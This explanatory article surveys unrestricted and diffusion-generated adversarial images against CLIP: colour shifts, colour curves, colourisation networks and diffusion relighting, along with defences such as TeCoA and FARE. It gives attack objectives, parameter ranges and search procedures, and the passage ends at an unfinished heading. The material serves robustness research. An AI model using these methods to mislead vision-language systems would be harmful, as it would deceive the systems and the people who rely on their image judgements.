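# Unrestricted and diffusion-generated adversarial images against CLIP

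## What counts as an unrestricted attack on CLIP

An unrestricted adversarial image is a picture that people label correctly and an image classifier labels wrongly, however much its pixels differ from those of any original photograph. An attacker can make one by tinting a photograph, changing its lighting, creasing the surface of the object, reworking the picture with an image generator, or generating a new picture. CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), a model that OpenAI released in 2021, is a frequent target. Researchers use it as a classifier and build its image encoder into systems that answer questions about pictures, such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, so a picture that misleads CLIP may mislead those systems too. Most published attacks on CLIP, and most defences, assume a much more limited attacker, who may change each pixel only by an amount that people do not notice.

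### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each converts its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Both kinds of embedding have the same length, so one can compare a picture directly with a sentence. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs and raised the cosine similarity of the true pairs while lowering that of the mismatched ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

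That training involves no list of classes. Someone who wants to classify pictures with CLIP writes one caption per candidate class, usually from the template "A photo of a {label}.", and compares the picture with every caption. For an image $x$ and captions $t_1, \dots, t_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp\big(s\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(s\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_j))\big)}$$

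where $\phi(x)$ is the image embedding, $\psi(t_k)$ is the embedding of the caption and $s$ is the logit scale, the inverse of a quantity known as the temperature. The fraction as a whole is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. CLIP's developers let training choose $s$ and capped it at 100. Later papers often just write 100, as *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) does. The class with the highest probability, which is the class whose caption lies closest to the picture, is the zero-shot label. "Zero-shot" means that nobody trained the model on that particular set of classes. The caption embeddings work as fixed classification weights, in the description of the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), so an attacker who controls only the picture has to move the image embedding.

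A small change in an image's embedding can be enough to change CLIP's prediction. Suppose the embedding of a teapot photo has a cosine of 0.28 with "A photo of a teapot." and 0.25 with "A photo of a vase." At a scale of 100, the scores are 28 and 25, so the odds in favour of the teapot are $e^{3}$, about 20 to 1. If those are the only two classes, CLIP gives the teapot a probability of 95%. Adding 998 classes with a cosine of 0.20 each lowers the probability to 72%, but the odds between teapot and vase stay the same. The preference for the teapot over the vase comes from a difference of 0.03 in cosine, which is less than two degrees of angle. If an attacker lowers the first cosine by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02, they become 0.26 and 0.27, and the odds are 2.7 to 1 for the vase.

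*TIMA* (2024), a paper on making CLIP robust, calls the gap between the cosine of the true class and that of its nearest rival the logit margin. CLIP's logit scale doesn't affect which class scores highest, but it turns a small margin into a large probability, so a 95% probability from CLIP is poor evidence that the image is far from other labels.

### The pixel budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered or constructed to make a model answer wrongly. To study such inputs, researchers first fix a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and how often the attacker may query the system. The usual threat model for CLIP starts from a photograph $x$ with the correct label $y$. In the notation of Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, the attacker looks for an image $z$ with

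$$\arg\max_{k}\, \cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_k)) \neq y, \qquad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The L-infinity norm on the right is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the L-infinity budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to four levels. Work on CLIP typically uses budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. Some papers instead measure the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared changes over the whole image. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by the full 4/255 gives an L2 distance of about 6.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

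The attacker in this literature usually has the model's weights and gradients. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) also assumes this "white-box" setting. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which calculates how each pixel should change to increase CLIP's classification loss, takes a small step in that direction, clips any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Researchers report either the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked images that the model mislabels, or the robust accuracy, which is the share that it still labels correctly.

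### TeCoA and FARE

The main defence is adversarial fine-tuning, which means further training of CLIP's image encoder on attacked images. Mao and colleagues published the first such method for CLIP, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in 2023. Its objective, as Schlarmann and colleagues write it, is

$$\min_{\phi}\, \sum_{i} \;\max_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{f_{y_i}(\phi, z)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(\phi, z)}}, \qquad f_k(\phi, z) = \cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_k)).$$

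The inner maximum represents the attacker, who searches the budget for the version of photograph $x_i$ that CLIP scores worst. The outer minimum adjusts the image encoder until even that version lands near the right caption. The formula uses cosines with no logit scale, which changes the size of the loss but not the label. The text encoder stays fixed, and the photographs and class names come from ImageNet, a database with 1,000 object classes. TeCoA therefore trains CLIP to resist small pixel changes that would push an ImageNet photograph away from its own caption and towards one of the other 999. An ordinary adversarial loss would break the link CLIP learned in pre-training between images and text, and *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of these defences, credits TeCoA with identifying this problem first.

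The name "TeCoA" covers more than one model, so a robust accuracy reported for it means little unless one knows which model was tested. Mao and colleagues trained with a budget of 1/255, two PGD steps and ten passes over the data, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). Schlarmann and colleagues found that ten PGD steps and two passes worked better, and they trained versions at 2/255 and 4/255.

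Schlarmann and colleagues had two complaints about the objective. Training against ImageNet's captions alone can badly distort the embeddings of everything ImageNet lacks. And cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so fine-tuning may stretch or shrink embeddings at will, which does damage in systems like LLaVA that use the embedding at its full length. Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), does without captions and labels:

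$$\min_{\phi}\, \sum_{i} \;\max_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is the original, untouched encoder. FARE trains the new encoder to give every slightly altered photograph nearly the embedding that the old encoder gave the clean one. It thus resists any small pixel change that would move the embedding, whichever class the movement would favour, and other systems can take the new encoder without retraining. Its authors also prove that a small drift in the embedding means a small drift in every cosine:

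$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x), \psi(t))\big| \le \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right)\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2 ,$$

with $\phi_{\text{FT}}$ for the fine-tuned encoder. The bound is correct but demanding. To guarantee the teapot's label, neither cosine may move by as much as 0.015, and the bound only promises that if the embedding drifts by less than 0.75% of its length. The case for FARE therefore rests on measured accuracy more than on the theorem.

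Later methods mostly vary what the fine-tuned encoder has to stay close to. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PMG-AFT as matching the original model's predictions, and AdvFLYP as training on image-text pairs from the web and matching both features and predictions. For TeCoA and FARE, the inner maximum covers only images within $\varepsilon$ of a training photograph. A tinted or relit copy usually lies outside that range, so neither loss rewards the right answer on it, and whether some robustness carries over has to be tested.

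### Removing the budget

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest in which defenders submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers, who have its code and weights, submit images. The images need not start from an original photograph or stay within a pixel distance of one. An attack succeeds if the model confidently gives one label and at least three human judges all agree that the image unambiguously shows the other. The object must fill at least half of the picture, with no part cut off or hidden. Drawings, toys and sculptures do not count, but photorealistic renderings do, so generated images could qualify.

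Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, gave the idea its formal version. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's label, $o(x)$ the label that people give, and $\mathcal{O}$ the set of images that look realistic to people. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

A perturbation-based example must also lie within $\varepsilon$ of a test photograph that has the same human label and that the classifier gets right. Every perturbation-based example is therefore also unrestricted, which means that the change can be any size.

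Read literally, the definition also includes ordinary mistakes. The best CLIP model of 2021 labelled 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, so if ImageNet's labels match human judgment, nearly a quarter of those photographs are unrestricted adversarial examples before any attack. Brown and colleagues accept this and list simple guess-and-check, trying pictures until one fails, among the ways to attack. The reported success rate of an attack therefore depends on which photographs are counted. Suppose CLIP labels 76 of 100 photographs correctly and an attack then flips 38 of the 76. The attack success rate is 50% among the photographs CLIP originally got right, and 62% among all 100 if the 24 original errors are included as successes.

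The pixel budget hides the attack and also ensures that the correct label stays the same. If a photograph shows a teapot, a copy that differs by at most four levels per pixel also shows a teapot, so nobody needs to check. Song and colleagues point out that earlier work depended on this. Without the budget, an attacker could reshape the teapot until it really is a vase, and CLIP's new label would then be correct. Pixel distance cannot be used to separate images that keep their correct label from images that don't. Dimming the teapot photograph by a tenth lowers a pixel at 200 to 180, a change five times the 4/255 budget, but the photograph still clearly shows a teapot. Changing a few hundred well-chosen pixels, however, can turn a 3 into an 8.

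People therefore have to judge whether each image shows the intended class, and the success rate depends on their judgments. Song and colleagues generated handwritten digits that fooled their target classifier by construction. The 88.8% success rate they report against one defence is the share of images in which a majority of five crowd workers saw the intended digit. For the digit 1, it was 57.3%. The defence had a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations, which Song and colleagues say they did not break because their attack falls under a different threat model.

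Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people reliably tell them apart. The classes in CLIP's usual tests are less clear-cut. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds called cranes, and the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset has classes for single breeds, so a judge who does not know the breeds cannot certify that an altered picture still shows the original one. The zero-shot rule also has no option to abstain, so CLIP always picks one of the $K$ captions, even when none of them fits.

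Brown and colleagues also estimated how little the small-budget threat model covers. They calculated that even with a generous budget of 16 levels, the images within reach of some ImageNet test photograph make up at most about 1 in $10^{4494}$ of all possible images. Their formula gives a far smaller fraction, near 1 in $10^{47354}$. Neither figure means much, because almost all possible images are static that nobody would label as anything. The important quantity is the number of recognisable pictures outside the budget, which we can't find by counting pixels.

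### How diffusion models make pictures

Several of the newer unrestricted attacks work through a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the basic recipe. It begins by ruining photographs. Take a photograph $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon .$$

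The step number $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. Under this schedule, about 0.6% of the photograph's strength remains at the last step. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ learns only to estimate the noise $\epsilon$ in a noisy picture $x_t$, by minimizing the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. Generation starts from pure noise, and each step subtracts part of the network's estimate and adds a little fresh noise, until $t$ reaches 0.

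Running diffusion on full-size pictures is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an encoder that compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into a picture. They then ran diffusion on the latents. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512 by 512 picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid. A small change to the latent spreads over many pixels, so a tight limit on the latent does not guarantee a small change to the pixels. The decoder was trained with loss terms that favour realistic local detail, so it tends to render the change as plausible texture or colour where a pixel attack would leave speckle. This helps explain why the method appeals to attackers.

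Text enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, and at several layers of the denoising network each position in the picture takes a weighted mixture of those vectors, with the weights depending on how well position and word match. On its own this steers the picture only loosely, and generators strengthen it with guidance. Dhariwal and Nichol's original version added, at every step, the gradient of a separate image classifier towards the desired class. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. They trained one network both with and without the condition $c$ (a class or a prompt) by blanking it at random, and at generation they combined the two estimates:

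$$\tilde\epsilon = (1 + w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z).$$

Here $z$ is the noisy picture or latent. The rule amplifies the difference the condition makes, and a larger $w$ gives pictures that fit the condition better and vary less. Many papers write the rule so that a weight of 1, not 0, means no extra guidance. Weights from different papers may therefore differ by one for the same amount of guidance.

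Ho and Salimans dropped the classifier partly because pushing an image along a classifier's gradient during generation can be seen as a gradient-based adversarial attack on that classifier. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) reintroduces a classifier to carry out such an attack. It uses classifier-free guidance to generate an image of the true class, and between steps it nudges the image along the victim classifier's gradient towards a wrong class. Dai, Liang and Xiao tested this on standard image classifiers, not on CLIP.

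To alter an existing photograph with a diffusion model, an attacker must first turn it into a noisy input that the model can denoise. One way is to add noise to the photograph up to some intermediate step, then denoise it with a new prompt. The other is diffusion inversion, which finds the noise from which the model would regenerate the photograph. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) made inversion practical with DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise, so the same starting noise always produces the same picture. Running DDIM in reverse, in enough small steps, turns a photograph into a noise that encodes it.

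Regenerating an inverted picture doesn't reproduce it exactly, because each reverse step is an approximation and guidance amplifies the errors, as *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) explains. The usual fix, null-text inversion, adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt until the regenerated path follows the inverted one, and *DIA* (2025) describes several others. Some error remains, so a picture that has gone through a generator may differ visibly from the original even without an attack. A careful evaluation would also test CLIP on photographs regenerated without an attack, to avoid attributing mistakes caused by the generator to the attack.

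### Photographs transformed, edited and generated

Attacks without a pixel budget produce three sorts of picture, and they call for different checks.

To make a transformed photograph, the attacker applies an operation with a few adjustable settings, such as a colour curve, a light source or a pattern of creases, and searches over those settings. Because the original exists, anyone can measure the distance between the two images. The operation mostly preserves shapes, and the original's label usually still applies, at least when the settings are moderate. Colour is an exception where it defines the class, since a lemon turned green may pass for a lime.

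An attacker can also start from a photograph and edit it with a generator. The attacker changes a latent, a prompt or the noise obtained by inverting the photograph, and the generator redraws the picture from that. The generator can change the object's colours and add, remove or replace its parts. The original label may therefore no longer apply and needs checking, even if the two pictures look alike at a glance.

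An image generated from scratch has no original from which to measure pixel distance. The class the attacker requests serves as its label. Dai and colleagues define an unrestricted example as any output of the generator for class $y$ that the classifier does not label $y$. This definition replaces the human verdict $o(x)$ used by Song and colleagues with the requested class. If the generator draws the wrong thing, a classifier that correctly identifies it therefore counts as fooled. Dai and colleagues note that older generators tend to draw the wrong class when under attack, and they warn that a high attack success rate can hide such failures.

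## Changing the colours of a photograph

An attacker can change the colours of a photograph without changing any of its shapes. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) describes an early attack of this kind. It relies on shape bias, a finding from psychology that people name objects more by shape than by colour. People would still call a blue frog a frog, so a classifier that matched human judgment would label it "frog".

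### One shift for every pixel

The attack works in a colour space called HSV, which describes each pixel by hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120 and blue at 240. Saturation runs from 0 for grey to 1 for the most vivid version of the colour. Value is the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue numbers, and it stands in for brightness. The attacker picks two numbers, $\delta_H$ and $\delta_S$, and applies them to the whole picture:

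$$x_H^* = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x_S^* = \mathrm{clip}(x_S + \delta_S, 0, 1), \qquad x_V^* = x_V .$$

Here hue runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 360 degrees. Hosseini and Poovendran shifted all pixels by the same amount because shifting each pixel by its own random amount leaves visible noise.

The attack draws its hue shift from the full circle, and even a mild shift can far exceed a pixel budget. Pure yellow has the red, green and blue values (255, 255, 0). Turning its hue 20 degrees towards green gives (170, 255, 0), a slightly greenish yellow. The HSV value is still 255, but the red channel has dropped by 85 levels, about 21 times a budget of 4/255. Within that budget, the hue of this yellow could turn by less than one degree.

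Keeping the value fixed preserves brightness only roughly. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 255, though blue looks much darker. Lowering the saturation can do more harm. At zero saturation, any colour with a value of 255 turns white, so a pure red stripe on a white sail disappears. The search therefore tries small saturation changes first. On trial $i$ of at most $N = 1{,}000$, it draws a random hue shift and a random saturation shift between $-i/N$ and $i/N$, and it stops as soon as the model's label changes. The attacker needs only the model's label for each trial, not its gradients.

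Hosseini and Poovendran tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as ship, frog and truck. The accuracy of VGG16, a standard image classifier, fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The accuracy of a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist small pixel changes also fell, from 87.3% to 8.4%. When Hosseini and Poovendran trained VGG16 on randomly recoloured pictures as well as the originals, its accuracy was 69.1% under attack and 89.9% on unaltered photographs. They warned that such a network probably remains vulnerable to other kinds of change.

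They judged by eye that the objects stayed recognisable. This is easy to accept for CIFAR-10, where no class depends on colour, but harder for ImageNet, where colour defines some classes. For example, a photograph of a Granny Smith apple no longer fits its label if the apple is turned red.

### Colouring networks and colour curves

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) argue that HSV-shifted pictures often look unrealistic, and that adjusting only two numbers gives the attacker little control over the outcome. In their test on ImageNet, the shift produced a wrong label chosen in advance only 1.20% of the time. Hosseini and Poovendran had managed 35.4% on CIFAR-10, where each image has only nine possible wrong labels.

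Their alternative, cAdv, uses a neural network that Zhang and colleagues had trained to colour black-and-white photographs. The network $\mathcal{C}$ takes three inputs: the lightness channel $X_L$ of the photograph, a few patches of colour $X_{ab}$ as hints, and a mask $M$ that marks where the hints go. The attacker keeps the lightness and searches for hints and a mask that make the coloured result fool the victim classifier $\mathcal{F}$:

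$$M^*, X_{ab}^* = \arg\min_{M, X_{ab}} J\big(\mathcal{F}(\mathcal{C}(X_L, X_{ab}, M)), t\big),$$

where $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants and $J$ is the classification loss for that class. Since the colouring network learned from real photographs, it tends to produce smooth colours that stop at the edges of objects.

cAdv could still paint a road purple, so it also limits where colours may change. The network gives each pixel a probability for every possible colour. For a road, nearly all the probability is on grey, but an umbrella could be almost any colour. cAdv groups the photograph's colours into eight clusters, finds the clusters where the network is most certain, and starts the search with 50 hints copied from the original colours there. The umbrella then changes more than the road. With hints from the four most certain clusters, cAdv made each of three standard classifiers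 give the chosen wrong label to at least 99.7% of photographs. The photographs came from ten ImageNet classes, and the classifiers had labelled them correctly before the attack. Crowd workers found it hard to tell the results from real photographs.

In another version, Bhattad and colleagues gave the colouring network no colour hints and adjusted its weights instead. The colours were garish but often matched the target class. An attack aimed at "golf cart" tinted the whole picture green, like the grass around most golf carts. An attack that made a classifier label a car as a tench, a freshwater fish, painted the road blue. This suggests that ordinary ImageNet classifiers associate colours with classes.

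Another line of work borrowed the colour curve from photo editing. A curve maps each old value of a colour channel to a new one, so an editor can, for example, raise the blue in the shadows and leave the highlights as they are. *Exposure* (2017), a paper on automatic photo retouching, approximates the curve by short straight segments, which makes it differentiable: a program can calculate how a small change to any segment alters the final picture. Zhao and colleagues turned this into an attack, which *RetouchUAA* (2023) calls the Adversarial Color Filter. Each channel has $K$ segments with heights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$, and a channel value $x$ between 0 and 1 that falls in segment $k$ becomes

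$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \theta_i + \big(Kx - (k-1)\big)\,\theta_k .$$

If every $\theta_i$ equals $1/K$, the photograph doesn't change. Suppose the attacker sets four segments in the blue channel to 0.25, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.25. Black and white don't change, but a value of 0.5 rises to 0.6. This is an increase of about 25 levels, more than six times the 4/255 budget.

The attacker finds the heights by following gradients. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes the objective of an early version as a loss that encourages misclassification plus a penalty on each height's distance from $1/K$. The penalty discourages strong tints, and its weight sets the trade-off between limiting colour change and getting a wrong label.

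With 64 segments per channel, the attack has 192 adjustable numbers, compared with 150,528 for a pixel attack on a 224 by 224 colour image. Two pixels of the same colour always receive the same new colour, so the curves cannot add speckle to an evenly coloured surface or recolour a teapot without recolouring a background of the same shade. *ALA* (2022), which applies a single curve of this kind to lightness, notes that differentiable filters need less work than the random search used by ColorFool. ColorFool finds the regions where people are sensitive to wrong colours and treats them separately when it recolours the picture at random. *RetouchUAA* is closer to ordinary editing. It divides the photograph into areas and optimises a sequence of retouching steps for each.

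### What unusual colours do to CLIP

Most of these attacks were developed on classifiers with a fixed list of classes. CLIP may use colour as evidence for a label, random colour changes may make it err more often, and an attacker who optimises the colours may be able to make it fail on almost every image. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two, because a model could use colour and still classify most recoloured images correctly.

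Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, provide the most direct evidence that CLIP uses colour. They compared image embeddings with the embeddings of single descriptive words. The embeddings of ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings of ImageNet's classes, are closer to "colorless" and "gray" than those of ordinary ImageNet photographs are, and farther from the names of colours, so CLIP's image embedding encodes colour. They used fruit to test separately whether the label depends on colour.

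They began with a public dataset of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable, sorted the class names into nine colour groups, and combined every colour with every class to make 333 search phrases, such as "purple lemon". They collected 20 web images per phrase and removed the irrelevant ones by hand, leaving 6,050 colour variants. CLIP-RN50, a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, correctly labelled 81.02% of the ordinary test photographs and 51.25% of the colour variants, even though no attacker was involved.

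Gare and colleagues attribute the whole 30-point fall to colour, but the test cannot establish this because style and image source changed too. The variants are different pictures from those in the ordinary test, and include sketches, drawings and artificially coloured fruit. But some variants have their usual colour, because every colour was paired with every class, producing phrases like "yellow lemon". This should make the fall smaller. Recolouring the same photographs would separate these effects. The mistakes are better evidence that CLIP uses colour, because it often chose a class that matched the colour of the fruit. For example, its prediction for a yellow eggplant shifted towards "lemon". Drawings alone do not easily explain this pattern.

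Gare and colleagues replaced the plain class names with prompts that included attributes chosen from sample images. Accuracy rose to 85.63% on the ordinary photographs and 55.09% on the variants, which still left a gap of about 30 points.

### Random colour changes and training data

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, did recolour the same photographs, the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They changed hue, saturation, contrast and brightness separately, drawing one random change per image without using the model's output. The hue could rotate by any angle, the factors for saturation and contrast lay between 0.1 and 1.9, and the brightness factor lay between 0.3 and 1.7. Their 36 models included six CLIP ViT-L/14 models, each trained on a different collection of image-text pairs, and they compared four of the six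 in detail. The table gives the attack success rate for each of those four, as a percentage of the images that the model had labelled correctly before the change.

| Model and training data | Pairs | Hue | Saturation | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 400 million | 16.1 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 15.0 |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 2.5 billion | 14.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 13.8 |
| DFN-2B | 2 billion | 10.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 9.7 |
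| EVA02 (LAION-2B and COYO-700M) | 2 billion | 11.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 8.7 |

These figures support the claim that random colour change hurts CLIP, but the harm is moderate. Turning the hue at random made the models lose between about one in nine and one in six of their correct answers. Some of those losses may not be errors, since a picture of a Granny Smith no longer shows one if its hue is turned far enough. Zimmerli and colleagues tested people only on pictures covered with geometric patterns, so their test doesn't show how many recoloured images keep their label.

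The values in the hue column are four to five times those in the saturation column. This fits the idea that wrong colours mislead CLIP more than missing colours do. A picture with a tenth of its saturation is almost grey, and a grey lemon gives CLIP less reason to prefer "lime" than a green one does. The comparison is loose, though, because half of the random saturation factors fall between 0.55 and 1.45, a mild change, while half of the hue rotations exceed 90 degrees.

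Within the MetaCLIP pair, six times as many training examples lowered the hue figure by only 1.6 points. The DFN-2B model, whose developers used a neural network to filter out poor image-text pairs, did better than the larger MetaCLIP model despite training on fewer pairs. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that filtering for quality, or combining several sources, preserves colour consistency better than MetaCLIP's method of selecting pairs by metadata. This is plausible for DFN-2B, but the evidence is weaker for EVA02. Although the paper describes the four architectures as identical, EVA02's image encoder uses a modified design and started from weights pre-trained on a different task, so the data was not the only difference.

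Random hue changes also affect models other than CLIP. In the same study, they turned 7.7% and 7.9% of the correct answers from two versions of BEiTv2, a smaller image model fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, into wrong ones. Those rates are lower than for any of the four CLIP models in the table, but BEiTv2 had the advantage of training on the classes in the test.

### Optimised colour curves against CLIP

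In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that optimised colour changes break CLIP. They ran Zhao and colleagues' curve attack on CLIP ViT-B/16, with 64 segments per channel and 50 optimisation steps, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.9% to 2.2%. Both figures include images that CLIP got wrong before the attack, so the attack succeeded on at least 96.6% of the images CLIP originally labelled correctly. A pixel attack with a budget of 4/255 reduces the same model's accuracy to 0.0%, so changing the 192 parameters of the colour curves is almost as effective as changing 150,528 pixel values separately.

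Optimisation may explain some of the gap between this result and the 11 to 16% for random hue turns, but the two experiments also used different CLIP models, and a set of curves can change colours in ways that a hue turn cannot. The older VGG16 experiment gives a cleaner comparison because it used one family of transformations throughout. A single random hue shift fooled VGG16 on a little over 14% of images, and up to 1,000 tries at hue and saturation together reduced its accuracy to 5.7%. The second figure cannot be calculated from the first. If every photograph had an independent 14% chance of failing on each try, 20 tries would fool the model on 95% of them, but in practice some photographs may fail at many hues and others at none. The random tests on CLIP therefore give only a lower bound on how often a persistent attacker could succeed with hue alone, and the true rate could be far higher.

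The 2.2% accuracy also does not measure how strange the attacked pictures look. *Exposure* found that eight segments were enough for typical colour curves, because professional adjustments are usually subtle. Sixty-four segments allow much sharper bends, and a weak penalty would let the attack use them. The result shows that for nearly every photograph some colour curve causes a failure, but not that a photographer would make such an edit. Showing that would require the size of each colour change and the judgements of people who saw the pictures.

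Nie and colleagues included the attack because they expected it to be difficult for their defence, which relies on the fine detail that pixel attacks add to a picture. A colour curve shifts broad areas at once and its effect survives blurring, so the defence raised accuracy only from 2.2% to 3.7%.

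## Changing the light: diffusion relighting and projected light

The effect of light depends on position, unlike that of a colour curve. A lamp to the left of a teapot brightens the spout, leaves the handle in shadow and lights part of the table, so an attacker who controls the light can change one side of an object without changing the other.

Earlier attacks of this kind mostly targeted traffic-sign classifiers. Zhong and colleagues (2022) cast a shadow over part of the sign, and Hsiao and colleagues (2024) used spots of natural light. Both attacks are baselines in the work on CLIP. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) object in *When Lighting Deceives* that such methods usually change the light only inside a hard-edged region, which leaves a visible boundary. Their Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA) relights the whole scene.

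### Relighting with a diffusion model

ITA describes the lighting as a handful of lamps. Each lamp $i$ has a position $(x_i, y_i)$, an intensity $I_i$ and a radius $r_i$, and its brightness at a point $z$ of the picture is

$$F_i(z) = I_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|z - (x_i, y_i)\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right).$$

The attack adds the lamps into a single light map. Liu and colleagues use three lamps, so the attacker has 12 numbers to set. Each lamp's intensity ranges from 0.5 to 1, and its radius from 10 to 50 pixels. A lamp with a radius of 50 has 61% of its peak brightness at 50 pixels from its centre, 14% at 100 pixels and 1% at 150. On a 640 by 480 pixel map, three such lamps leave about two-thirds of the area nearly dark.

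The map alone would only look like bright blobs drawn on the photograph. ITA therefore applies the lighting with IC-Light, a latent diffusion model trained to relight photographs. Because IC-Light has learned how light falls on surfaces, it can extend highlights and shadows into parts of the scene that the map barely reaches. It also redraws every pixel, including those the attacker did not want to change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's randomness can overexpose or underexpose a picture.

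The attack looks for lamps that make CLIP doubt the true label $y$ without changing the picture too much. With $X$ for the photograph, $X'$ for the relit version and $\Lambda_i$ for the four numbers of lamp $i$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Lambda}\; \log p_y(X') + \alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(X, X') + \beta \sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\; \delta - \|\Lambda_i - \Lambda_j\|\big).$$

LPIPS is a distance between two images, computed from a neural network's features and meant to approximate how different the images look to people. The last term penalises lamps that crowd together, since otherwise three lamps could merge into one. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 50$. They write the objective as a sum to maximise, with $-\log p_y$ and both penalties added. As printed, this would reward distorted pictures and crowded lamps, so the signs above follow their description of each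 term's purpose.

The strength of the penalties depends on the logit scale, which Liu and colleagues omit when they write $p_y$ as a softmax over plain cosines. Without the scale, lowering the true caption's cosine by 0.04 improves the first term by only about 0.04, while two identical lamps add a penalty of 0.5, so the penalties would dominate the search. At CLIP's usual scale of 100, the same drop in cosine improves the first term by up to 4, and the penalties become a mild preference.

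### Searching without gradients

ITA chooses the lamps with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that needs only a score for each candidate. In each round it draws 20 candidates from a bell-shaped probability distribution over the 12 numbers, squeezes them into the allowed ranges, has IC-Light render each one, and scores the results. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates, stretches it in the directions that worked, and adjusts how widely to sample next. The search stops after 200 rounds, or earlier if the best score stops improving. One photograph takes up to 4,000 renderings, or about 40 GPU minutes according to the supplement to *When Lighting Deceives* (2025).

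The denoising steps of a diffusion model are passes through a neural network, which has gradients, though keeping them for a long chain of steps takes a lot of memory. Liu and colleagues chose CMA-ES because they regard IC-Light as non-differentiable, which is too strong a claim. *Light as Deception* (2025) presents a related attack, LightD, that also uses IC-Light. ChatGPT proposes the starting lights, and the attack then adjusts both the lighting parameters and the reference lighting image, using gradients for the image.

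When Liu and colleagues varied the number of lamps, two gave the highest success rate, but their main experiments use three. Three lamps cannot exactly reproduce the effect of two, because no lamp can go below half intensity, and a third lamp also adds parameters to search with the same number of candidates. A better optimiser or better settings would probably lower CLIP's accuracy further, so its accuracy under ITA is an upper limit on its accuracy against this kind of relighting.

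### A triangle of coloured light

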